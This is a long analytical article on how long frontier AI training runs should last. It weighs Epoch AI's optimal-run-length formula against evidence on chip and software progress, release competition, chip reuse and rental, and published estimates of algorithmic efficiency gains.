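Rising budgets therefore matter once software is improving. With improving chips and software but a fixed budget, the optimal run was 14.6 months. At the new optimum, chips added after the start supply about 40% of the run's compute, and they all use the methods chosen at the start. A later start would give them better methods. The more a budget grows during a run, the more compute uses outdated methods, so the developer has a stronger reason to wait.

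The full set of results is:

| What improves over time | Can chips be added during the run? | Optimal run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, software and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, software and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

These are the figures to use, because parts of the article's text are out of date. The original calculation for the last case mistakenly put budget growth at 3.84 instead of 1.03, which gave an optimum of 2.5 months. Epoch AI fixed an error in the chips-and-budgets case in September 2022, and corrected this one in June 2023 after readers pointed out the discrepancy. But the summary still gives a limit of "less than 3 months" for developers that cannot upgrade their hardware, and the conclusion still has a range that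 starts at 2.5 months. The conclusion also gives 1.2 to 3.6 years for developers that can add chips, although the newest case falls below that range. Older copies of the article, with 2.5 months in the table itself, are still in circulation.

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI acknowledged that the software estimate was the weakest number in the original article. It came from image recognition and predated the main work on how to divide compute between a language model's size and its training data. Later estimates of software progress were higher, and by 2023, according to *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a newer Epoch AI figure had lowered the ceiling based on chips and software from 14.6 months to about 10.

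In July 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the optimal run length, with software improving by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35. The combined growth rate is 1.40, so the optimal length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. People now usually cite this as the nine-month limit. Epoch AI's interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, reflecting the uncertainty in both trends.

The result depends mostly on software progress. If chips stopped improving, the optimum would rise only to 10.9 months. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* found that the average price-performance of the AI chips sold each quarter had improved by 49% a year since 2023, and using that faster rate lowers the optimum only to 8.0 months. The software rate is far more uncertain, and researchers disagree about how to measure it.

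An example Sevilla gave Filan provides a rough check on the combined rate. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $700. He estimated that the original cost around $100,000 in 2019. A 143-fold fall in cost over five years is a continuous rate of 0.99 a year, which would make the optimal run length about a year. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from one model that is tiny by today's standards, but it is within Epoch AI's interval.

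Epoch AI left rising budgets out of the update because it thought developers could add new chips during a run. But under the equation it published ten months later, rising budgets still shorten the optimal run if software is also improving, even when developers can add chips. With the updated rates for chips and software, and budgets still growing at 1.03, the equation gives an optimal run length of about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

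### How much a longer run loses

A developer can make a training run months longer or shorter than the optimal length and lose very little, so the optimum is not a limit.

Suppose a run lasts *x* times the optimal length. It has *x* times as long to compute as the optimal run, but it also starts (*x* − 1)/*g* years earlier, so its chips and methods are worse by a factor of e^(*x* − 1). Dividing the first number by the second gives its effective compute per dollar as a share of the maximum:

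**share of maximum = x × e^(1 − x)**

With an optimum of 8.6 months, the shares are:

| Multiple of the optimal length | Run length | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 months | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 months | 82% |
| 0.75 | 6.4 months | 96% |
| 1 | 8.6 months | 100% |
| 1.5 | 12.9 months | 91% |
| 2 | 17.2 months | 74% |
| 3 | 25.7 months | 41% |

Any run between about 5 and 13 months yields at least 90% of the maximum. The year-long run and the six-month run at the start of this section would each reach about 94%. If the equation with rising budgets is right and the best length is 6.6 months, a developer that trains for 8.6 months loses only about 3%.

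"Ceiling" is therefore a misleading word for the nine-month figure. A developer short of power or chips could reasonably train for a year and accept 6% less than the maximum. The 318-day run in the earlier projection for 2030 would yield 98% of the maximum, so technological progress at these rates does not rule out the longer runs that EPRI's example relies on.

Under the same formula, longer runs also look less attractive than they did in the previous section. Going from 100 days to 8.6 months on the same chips multiplies training compute by 2.6. But if the deadline is fixed, the longer run must start more than five months earlier, with older chips and methods, so effective compute per dollar rises by a factor of only 1.4.

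Losses become severe for runs of several years. A two-year run yields 46% of the maximum. In the podcast, Sevilla compared a ten-year run with a competitor's run that starts in the final year. If progress continued at the 2025 rates for the whole decade, the competitor would get about 29,000 times as much effective compute from the same budget. In a reply to a reader, Besiroglu said one implication for AI safety is that highly capable models trained in secret for years are unlikely to take the world by surprise.

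Epoch AI expected developers to stay below its limits for reasons that the formula leaves out. Progress is unpredictable, and uncertain investors tend to avoid committing money to long projects. Hardware failures and bugs also interrupt large runs. Meta's logbook for its OPT language model describes a cluster of 128 servers that could rarely train for more than a day or two without a failure. The argument about uncertainty is persuasive, but the one about failures is weaker. If failures waste the same share of every week, they reduce the output of short and long runs equally and leave the optimal length unchanged. They favor shorter runs only if the damage builds up, for example when a bug forces the developer to discard months of work.

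### Developers without a fixed deadline

Epoch AI argues that competition has much the same effect as the assumed fixed deadline, which looks artificial because real developers can often postpone a release if a model is still improving. Many developers start runs at different times, and in any quarter the model released with the most compute will come from the developer whose run was closest to the optimal length. Developers that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind, even if none has calculated an optimum.

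The argument that a later start can overtake a long run holds only if the developers have similar budgets. A run of half the optimal length achieves 82% of the maximum yield per dollar, so a developer can make up the difference by spending 21% more. Budgets at different companies vary by far more than that. A developer that trains for three years could fall behind its competitors, but comparing competitors would probably not show whether a six-month run is better than a twelve-month one.

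In the older version of the argument, which needs no deadline, Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the job and asked when it would finish. A developer can do the same with a target level of capability. Suppose reaching the target would take 18 months with current methods and the chips the developer can afford today. At Epoch AI's 2025 rates, the developer should wait 6.4 months and then train for 8.6, finishing three months sooner than if it had started immediately. If the job would take 12 months today, the best plan is to wait about three months, but this saves only about two weeks.

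*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* rejects the formula as a description of past decisions but still finds most of its limits plausible. It gives another reason why the formula can set an upper limit, which is that a developer that also cares about speed will choose a shorter run than one that cares only about compute per dollar. In a later comment on the article, an Epoch AI researcher expected a limit of about a year to be "roughly binding" as long as chips and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have in recent years.

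## The case that release schedules and available chips decide

The formula in the previous section describes a developer that picks a deadline, saves its money and buys chips on the best possible day. Companies rarely seem to plan this way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave an example in an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Meta had run short of chips for recommending short videos on Instagram and Facebook. It ordered enough to fix that, then doubled the order in case it needed more chips for something else. It had no particular language model in mind, but it already had the chips when it wanted to train one.

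Zuckerberg also explained why Meta stopped training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model was still improving after about 15 trillion tokens, which Meta had not expected, but Meta wanted chips to test ideas for Llama 4. The run had taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). At 40% utilization, one of Meta's two main training clusters, with roughly 24,000 chips, could have doubled that compute in about eight days.

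### A test against past training runs

*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* checked whether developers behave as the formula assumes. It came out of a spring 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, so Epoch AI's own staff helped test its model.

The author combined several Epoch AI datasets into a list of 746 training runs. Most had no recorded length, and after filtering only 95 remained for most of the analysis. The longest, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months.

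By 2023 a higher estimate of software progress had lowered the strictest of Epoch AI's limits from 6.5 months to 5.4. The six-month run exceeded it, so *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* counts that limit as falsified. That is too strong a conclusion, because if the optimal length is 5.4 months, a six-month run still yields 99% of the maximum. All the other limits were consistent with the data, though the author concedes that many different models would have passed the same test.

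The author then looked for signs that developers were trying to maximize compute per dollar. A developer that times its runs to get better chips should train on new ones, but the average run used a chip that was 2.54 years old. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 0.281 a year, a chip of that age offers about half the price-performance of a new one, since e^(0.281 × 2.54) is about 2.04.

A longer run has to start earlier, so the formula also implies that among runs from the same year, the longer ones should use chips with lower price-performance. The author found this pattern only in 2016, which had just four runs.

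Longer runs got far more compute per dollar. Among runs of more than 100 hours, length accounted for 85% of the variation in compute per dollar. The author argues that developers can't have been optimizing very hard, because they could have got more for their money by training longer. The author is more than 95% confident that the formula does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that this will remain true.

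But the relationship between length and compute per dollar follows largely from the method. The author calculated each run's compute as its length multiplied by the chips' peak speed and a fixed utilization of 30%, and its cost as the full purchase price of the chips. Compute per dollar is then length multiplied by price-performance and a constant. Run lengths in the data varied by several orders of magnitude and chips varied much less, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. The wide spread of lengths is better evidence, because developers that all followed the formula would have chosen similar lengths.

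The test for a trade-off is also weak. The author looked up a price for each chip model, and most of the chips were Nvidia V100s or A100s, so price-performance could take only a few values in any one year. The price comparisons exclude Google's TPUs because customers can rent them but not buy them.

The age of the chips is harder to explain away, although 2.54 years overstates how far they lag behind the best chips on sale. New generations arrive only every one to two years, so even the best chip on sale is often already a year old.

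A more serious problem is that few of these runs were near the frontier. In a repeat of the analysis limited to runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the chips were even older, averaging three years. But a single H100 can do 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days, and GPT-4 took roughly 200,000 times as much. We can learn little about a company planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars from a university group that trains a small model on whatever chips its department owns.

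The author also emailed many AI researchers. Many did not reply, and many of those who did could not discuss the subject. The most useful answers came from people around EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models. They said that progress in chips and software is too hard to predict to plan around, and that a promising new training method can lengthen a run when researchers switch to it partway through. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware midway, but this claim is second-hand and less reliable than their account of their own habits.

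The author ended with two rough estimates that do not use the formula. The first is a soft limit of six months, the length of a 2019 run that no later run in the data had exceeded. The second extends the trend in each year's longest run to 2030, which gives 6.6 months. That trend may partly reflect sample size, because the dataset has many more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from earlier years, and the longest run in a larger sample tends to be longer.

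### Another week of training or an earlier release

In his reply to the article, Sevilla suggests that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release. He still defends a limit of about a year on training runs.

These two positions are compatible. Under the scaling laws, each doubling of compute brings a roughly similar improvement, so an extra week improves the model less the longer the run has lasted. On the same chips, another week adds 14% to the compute of a 50-day run, 7% to that of a 100-day run and 3.5% to that of a 200-day run. There is no reason to expect the harm from a week's delay to shrink in the same way, because competitors keep improving.

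A rough calculation shows where the balance might fall. Suppose a developer starts today on chips it already has, and wants its model to have as much effective compute as possible relative to the frontier on the day of release. Its own compute is proportional to the run length, *L*. If the frontier's effective compute grows at a continuous rate of *r*, then:

**position relative to the frontier ∝ L × e^(−rL)**

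This is highest when *L* is 1/*r*. Frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year and software progress contributes another factor of 3, for a combined factor of 12.6. The rate *r* is therefore ln 12.6, or 2.53 per year, and the best run lasts 1/2.53 years, or 4.7 months.

The answer depends on which models the developer has to beat. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that the models with the most compute are not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. If compute triples in that time, *r* falls to 1.54 and the best run lengthens to 7.8 months.

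The calculation leaves out the revenue a company loses while it waits and the other work its chips could do. Both are reasons to stop training sooner, so Sevilla can still treat the formula's result as an upper limit while accepting that developers do not use it.

### Chips keep their value after a run

Epoch AI's formula counts the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of each run. Developers usually reuse the chips for other work, so the formula greatly overstates the cost of a short run on many chips.

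The datasets behind the 2023 test originally used a more realistic method, which spread the purchase price over two years and charged each run only for the time it took. The author replaced those costs with full purchase prices to match the formula. The table compares the two methods for three plans with the same training compute, at $31,000 per chip.

| Plan | Full purchase price | Share of price over two years |
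|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips for 200 days | $1.6 billion | $425 million |
| 100,000 chips for 100 days | $3.1 billion | $425 million |
| 1 million chips for 10 days | $31 billion | $425 million |

The 10-day plan costs 20 times as much as the 200-day plan if the chips have no other use. But if the chips always have other work, all three plans cost the same, and the 10-day plan can start latest and use the newest methods. This objection is therefore a reason to expect runs shorter than the formula's optimum.

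Chip quality still matters to a developer that can reuse its chips. Epoch AI notes that buying chips now means giving up the chance to buy better ones later. But developers choose chips for a whole fleet, which will serve many runs over several years, and they have usually chosen by the time a particular run is ready to start.

### Why unlimited rental would favor very short runs

A developer that rents chips by the hour pays only for the chip-hours it uses. Its total compute is its budget multiplied by the compute each dollar rents, so the length of the run makes no difference. For a given budget, total compute depends only on the date of the run, and a later run always gets more.

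Suppose a developer can afford to rent 240 million chip-hours, enough for 100,000 chips for 100 days. It could instead wait 90 days and rent a million chips for the last ten. If rental prices keep pace with hardware progress, chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of 1.40 a year, so the same money would buy 41% more effective compute (e^(1.40 × 90/365) ≈ 1.41). Renting ten million chips for only the final day would raise the gain to 46%. By this logic, the developer should wait until the last moment and then rent as many chips as its budget allows.

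Epoch AI accepted this point in its original article. It said its formula would not apply to a rented run that needs only a small part of the available capacity, and that the renter should wait and then train briefly on many chips. It did not study this case in depth because it was mainly interested in the largest runs.

Those runs reach a point where extra chips save little time. They also need more chips than anyone can rent at short notice. The leading companies don't hold most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But other customers are using most of the rest, and a cloud company has little reason to keep a million chips free for someone who wants them for ten days.

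Large rentals tend to run for years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement, disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters through May 2029. The $480 million cost of the 240 million chip-hours above is less than 12 days of that rent. Anthropic owes the rent whatever it does with the chips, so unless it cancels, it is in much the same position as an owner.

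Smaller developers may have more freedom. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax gets all its research and development compute from cloud services. A company of that size is more likely than a large one to find the compute it needs for a short run, although a long contract would limit it in the same way.

### What a long run displaces

For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, run length is the compute it wants divided by the combined speed of the chips it can spare. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* applies this to a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 needed to be to continue the growth of earlier GPT models. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A three-month run would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, or around half the total.

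You told Transformer that this would have been "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, serving customers took 44% of OpenAI's compute, so the run would have used almost everything left for research. Using a quarter of the chips for six months would not have helped much, because the run would have taken the same number of chip-hours and the model would have arrived three months later.

Developers could use chip-hours at this scale for a great deal of other research. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. In the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took, the site could do about 70. A developer that gave the whole site to one run of that length would give up dozens of large experiments.

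Spending figures suggest that companies value such experiments highly. As noted earlier, final runs took a small share of spending at companies of very different sizes (about 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax). OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million over 12-month periods.

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for Hailuo 02, a video model. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. All the shares measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

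With shares this low, the number of chips a company has isn't a hard limit on its final run. A company that spends 10% of its research compute on final runs could double that share by cutting everything else by 11%. If it doesn't, it presumably expects to gain more from its other experiments.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a company should make sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run. Under the argument for a ceiling on run length, companies should wait for better methods. A company that spends two more months on experiments is in effect doing this, though it is producing some of the progress itself.

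### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI faced this choice in 2025. In February it released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. No single cluster was big enough. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to train the model across several clusters. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

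Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. In You's view, OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Yet the pretraining seems to have worked. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how performance rises with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend would predict. The problem was that developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model.

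The most important advance was the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which took off around September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer could replace $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training.

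OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or pretrained an even larger model and applied them to that. Epoch AI argues that either plan would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. Larger models run more slowly on reinforcement learning tasks, and good training data for this stage takes time to collect.

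OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model, but it was under intense pressure to release something better by the summer.

Outside analysts inferred this account, and OpenAI may have had other motives, such as the lower cost of serving a smaller model. Epoch AI is unsure how much that saving mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

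The case also fits the argument for a ceiling. At Epoch AI's central estimate, software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, so a tenfold saving takes about two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1). GPT-4.5 therefore looks like a large run that a later model overtook with better methods. Competition explains why OpenAI did not take the extra time to combine those methods with the larger run.

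Epoch AI did not expect models to stay small. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, and at that pace reasoning training would soon cost as much as pretraining. Further gains would then require a bigger budget for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

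### Release intervals in 2026

Releases have become much more frequent since then. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. These figures come from a chart that circulated on X, and they depend on which models count as major. The report's own count is 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days.

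The gaps are longer within a single line of models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, gaps of 57 and 60 days. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, presents as a challenge to Anthropic's newest model. GPT-6 Astra followed 69 days later, on September 3, and two more GPT-6 models came out 19 days after that.

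The pace has not been steady. Siegler (2026) thought the race had almost paused when he wrote *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* in mid-August. He pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

Two weeks later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. 21世纪经济报道's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026) reports that one model overtook another after only five hours. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up. He attributed part of the rush to people returning from their summer holidays. OpenAI and Anthropic also had reason to compete for attention because both were preparing to go public.

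Customers also switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers, in which the half-life of an AI model was six weeks and most AI traffic went to models less than two months old. If use of a model halves every six weeks, only about a fifth remains after 100 days. That exaggerates the business lost to a late release, because many customers move to a newer model from the same company, and software developers probably switch more readily than most users. Even so, a company that goes 100 days without a new model risks losing substantial business.

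A developer can release models frequently even if its training runs are long. It can build several releases on one pretrained model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or it can overlap its runs. To release a newly pretrained model every 60 days, for example, it could start a 180-day run every 60 days, with three running at once on a third of its chips each, or it could put all its chips on one 60-day run at a time. Both plans give each model the same training compute and release date, but the shorter runs start 120 days later. With software improving by a factor of 3 a year, the later start gives each model 44% more effective compute.

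A developer that wants frequent releases of new pretrained models therefore has good reason to train them one after another in short runs, as long as its chips can work together efficiently on a single run. But each model then gets only 60 days of the fleet's output. The developer could give each model three times as much training compute by releasing a third as often.

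## How fast do chips and methods improve, and what does waiting gain?

Starting the 60-day runs 120 days later increases effective compute by 44% if software improves by a factor of 3 a year. The same delay gains only 17% if the factor is 1.6, and more than doubles effective compute if it is 10. Published estimates of software progress cover this range.

### How researchers measure software progress

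Researchers measure software progress by fixing a level of performance and comparing the compute that an old method and a new one need to reach it. If the new method needs a third as much, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Nobody trains models with old and new methods side by side at frontier scale, so the estimates come from small experiments or from statistics on models that differ in many ways.

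Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared newer image-recognition networks with AlexNet, a 2012 network that began the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained each newer network only until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

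The 44-fold gain, which Epoch AI used for its original limit, equals about 1.7-fold a year. The total is sensitive to small choices. The measured gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of their 90 passes through the training data, when the model had almost reached its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also found faster progress in translation and in the games Go and Dota.

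For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics. They collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that includes the date:

**prediction error = A / (N^α × e^(pt)) + B / (D^β × e^(qt))**

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and *t* the time in years. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. In an ordinary scaling law, error falls only when developers use larger models or more data. Adding *p* and *q* makes error also fall from year to year when model size and the amount of data stay the same. Effective compute grows at a continuous rate of *p*/α + *q*/β.

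Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their main estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. This is the "3 times a year" that most discussions of run length use.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no two models in the data show a gain that large. It cannot separate better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill noted that if developers with more compute had better or worse methods than others, the estimate could be far too low or too high. Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers, has since called this objection potentially devastating.

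### Higher estimates from recent models

Tests of language models go out of date within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same. Frontier models improved faster than their compute could explain, and the researchers attributed the rest of the improvement to software.

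The researchers' central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but it depends heavily on which Llama models they used to measure the effect of compute. Using Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20. Each generation had only four models, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a different result.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimates. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked at several capability levels. For each one, he looked for models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how quickly that compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average using weights he chose himself was about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from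 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

Such a wide spread suggests that the method is unreliable, as one critic argued in the comments on the full post. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim about the two models. Scher's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

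Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and they know the goal is achievable. Many of the newer models also score well partly because they reason for longer when they answer, which uses compute that is not included in training compute. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it cannot expect to gain this much by waiting.

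In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, counting both pretraining and post-training. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

Ho also explains why a factor of 10 a year is hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If methods had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. He suggests that better data accounts for much of the gain, and that some methods become more valuable as runs get larger.

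### Lower estimates from experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with individual innovations removed or replaced. Most of the innovations made little difference, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the innovations together gave only 7.9-fold.

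The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017's notable models, the gap was about 77-fold.

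A 2022 study known as Chinchilla led to another gain that grows with scale by showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

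These experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about four orders of magnitude in compute. A small error in the LSTM's scaling curve could change the total a lot. The researchers did not test better data, reinforcement learning, or any innovations from after 2023.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used a public competition as another check. Entrants try to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same data and eight H100s, so a faster time must come from better methods. Starting from 2019, Gundlach calculates that methods improved by about 1.6 times a year. Almost all of the improvement came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster. Including better data raises the rate to about 2.2 times a year.

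The competition may overstate the gains that matter for large models, because some winning tricks work only on models the size of those in the competition. Gundlach also lowers the estimated cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 to between $43,000 and $50,000, from Karpathy's earlier estimate of $100,000. With this lower starting cost, Karpathy's $700 copy implies slower progress than the rough check in the ceiling section suggested, and the optimal run length from that check rises from about 12 months to 14.

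Better data may have contributed more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest of both reduced it by a factor of only about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 40 million times less than Grok 3, and they suspect that careful filtering of data matters less for larger models.

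Small-scale experiments therefore give rates of roughly 1.6 to 2.2, while most statistical estimates for larger models are between 3 and 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6, from a single 2024 study. Some of the disagreement must come from post-training, which the experiments leave out. The rest could come from gains that appear only at large scale, or from errors in the statistical estimates.

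### What the estimates imply for run length

The table gives the optimal run length, 1/*g*, for these rates, with chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year. It also compares a 100-day run and a year-long run with the optimum, in effective compute per dollar.

| Software progress per year | Optimal run length | 100-day run, share of maximum | One-year run, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 15.6 months | 46% | 97% |
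| 2 times | 12.1 months | 56% | 100% |
| 3 times | 8.6 months | 71% | 94% |
| 6 times | 5.7 months | 88% | 70% |
| 10 times | 4.6 months | 95% | 52% |
| 50 times | 2.8 months | 99% | 17% |

If software improves by a factor of 2 or 3 a year, a developer loses almost nothing by training for a year. If it improves by a factor of 10, a year-long run achieves only about half of what the same money could buy. The 318-day run in the 2030 projection, which looked nearly optimal at a factor of 3, would achieve 64% of what its budget could buy.

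A developer that is catching up should choose an even shorter run. At Scher's overall estimate of 20, the optimum is 3.6 months.

Under Ho's best guess, a run of two to four months yields between 77% and 99% of the maximum, so current practice looks close to optimal. But developers may keep runs short because of release schedules and competing uses for their chips, so this match is not evidence that his guess is right.

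### How much of the gain comes from waiting

The formula assumes that a developer gets better methods simply by starting later. This may be wrong for methods that become more valuable with scale.

Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer in 2018, then makes its training runs larger every year without changing anything else. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained with the same compute grows each year, so a study that uses the LSTM as its baseline will show steady software progress. But the developer would have gained nothing by waiting a year and then training with the same compute, because its methods did not change.

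Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts, a more recent design that uses only part of a model for each token. They assume that it always halves the compute a Transformer needs. As runs grow, its measured advantage over an LSTM increases by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays the same. A developer choosing a starting date should compare future methods with the ones it would use today, but most published estimates use a much older baseline.

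Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which showed a larger total gain. Gundlach and colleagues spread the same fixed-compute gain over a longer period, 2012 to 2023, and get a factor of 1.58 a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

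If chips improve at the usual rate and training methods double in efficiency every 7 months, the optimal run lasts 8.1 months. With doubling times of 13 and 18 months for methods, it lasts about 13 and 16 months. Even these doubling times may be too short for a developer deciding whether to wait now, because most of the gain at fixed compute came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

However, if the next major innovation also works best at large scale, a frontier developer will gain much more from it than the small experiments suggest. Forethought cites studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute and reaches 7-fold or 20-fold, well above the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assume. It also suspects that reinforcement learning works better on larger models, but no one has measured this cleanly.

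The gain from waiting is therefore less predictable than the smooth formula implies. In most years, a developer that postpones a run of fixed size may get only modest improvements. Occasionally it will get something like the Transformer, and a rival that has just begun a long run will wish it had waited. Developers have some idea of what their own researchers are about to finish, which is probably a better guide than a ten-year average to whether a month's delay is worthwhile.

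A developer doesn't have to delay pretraining to use better post-training methods, because post-training happens afterward. Ho's review lists a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, from the 2024 study, and another factor of 3 for post-training, from an informal Anthropic estimate. Multiplied together they give 9, close to his best guess of 10. If that split is roughly right, only progress in pretraining is a reason to delay the start of pretraining, and the optimal length for that stage is 8.6 months rather than 4.6.

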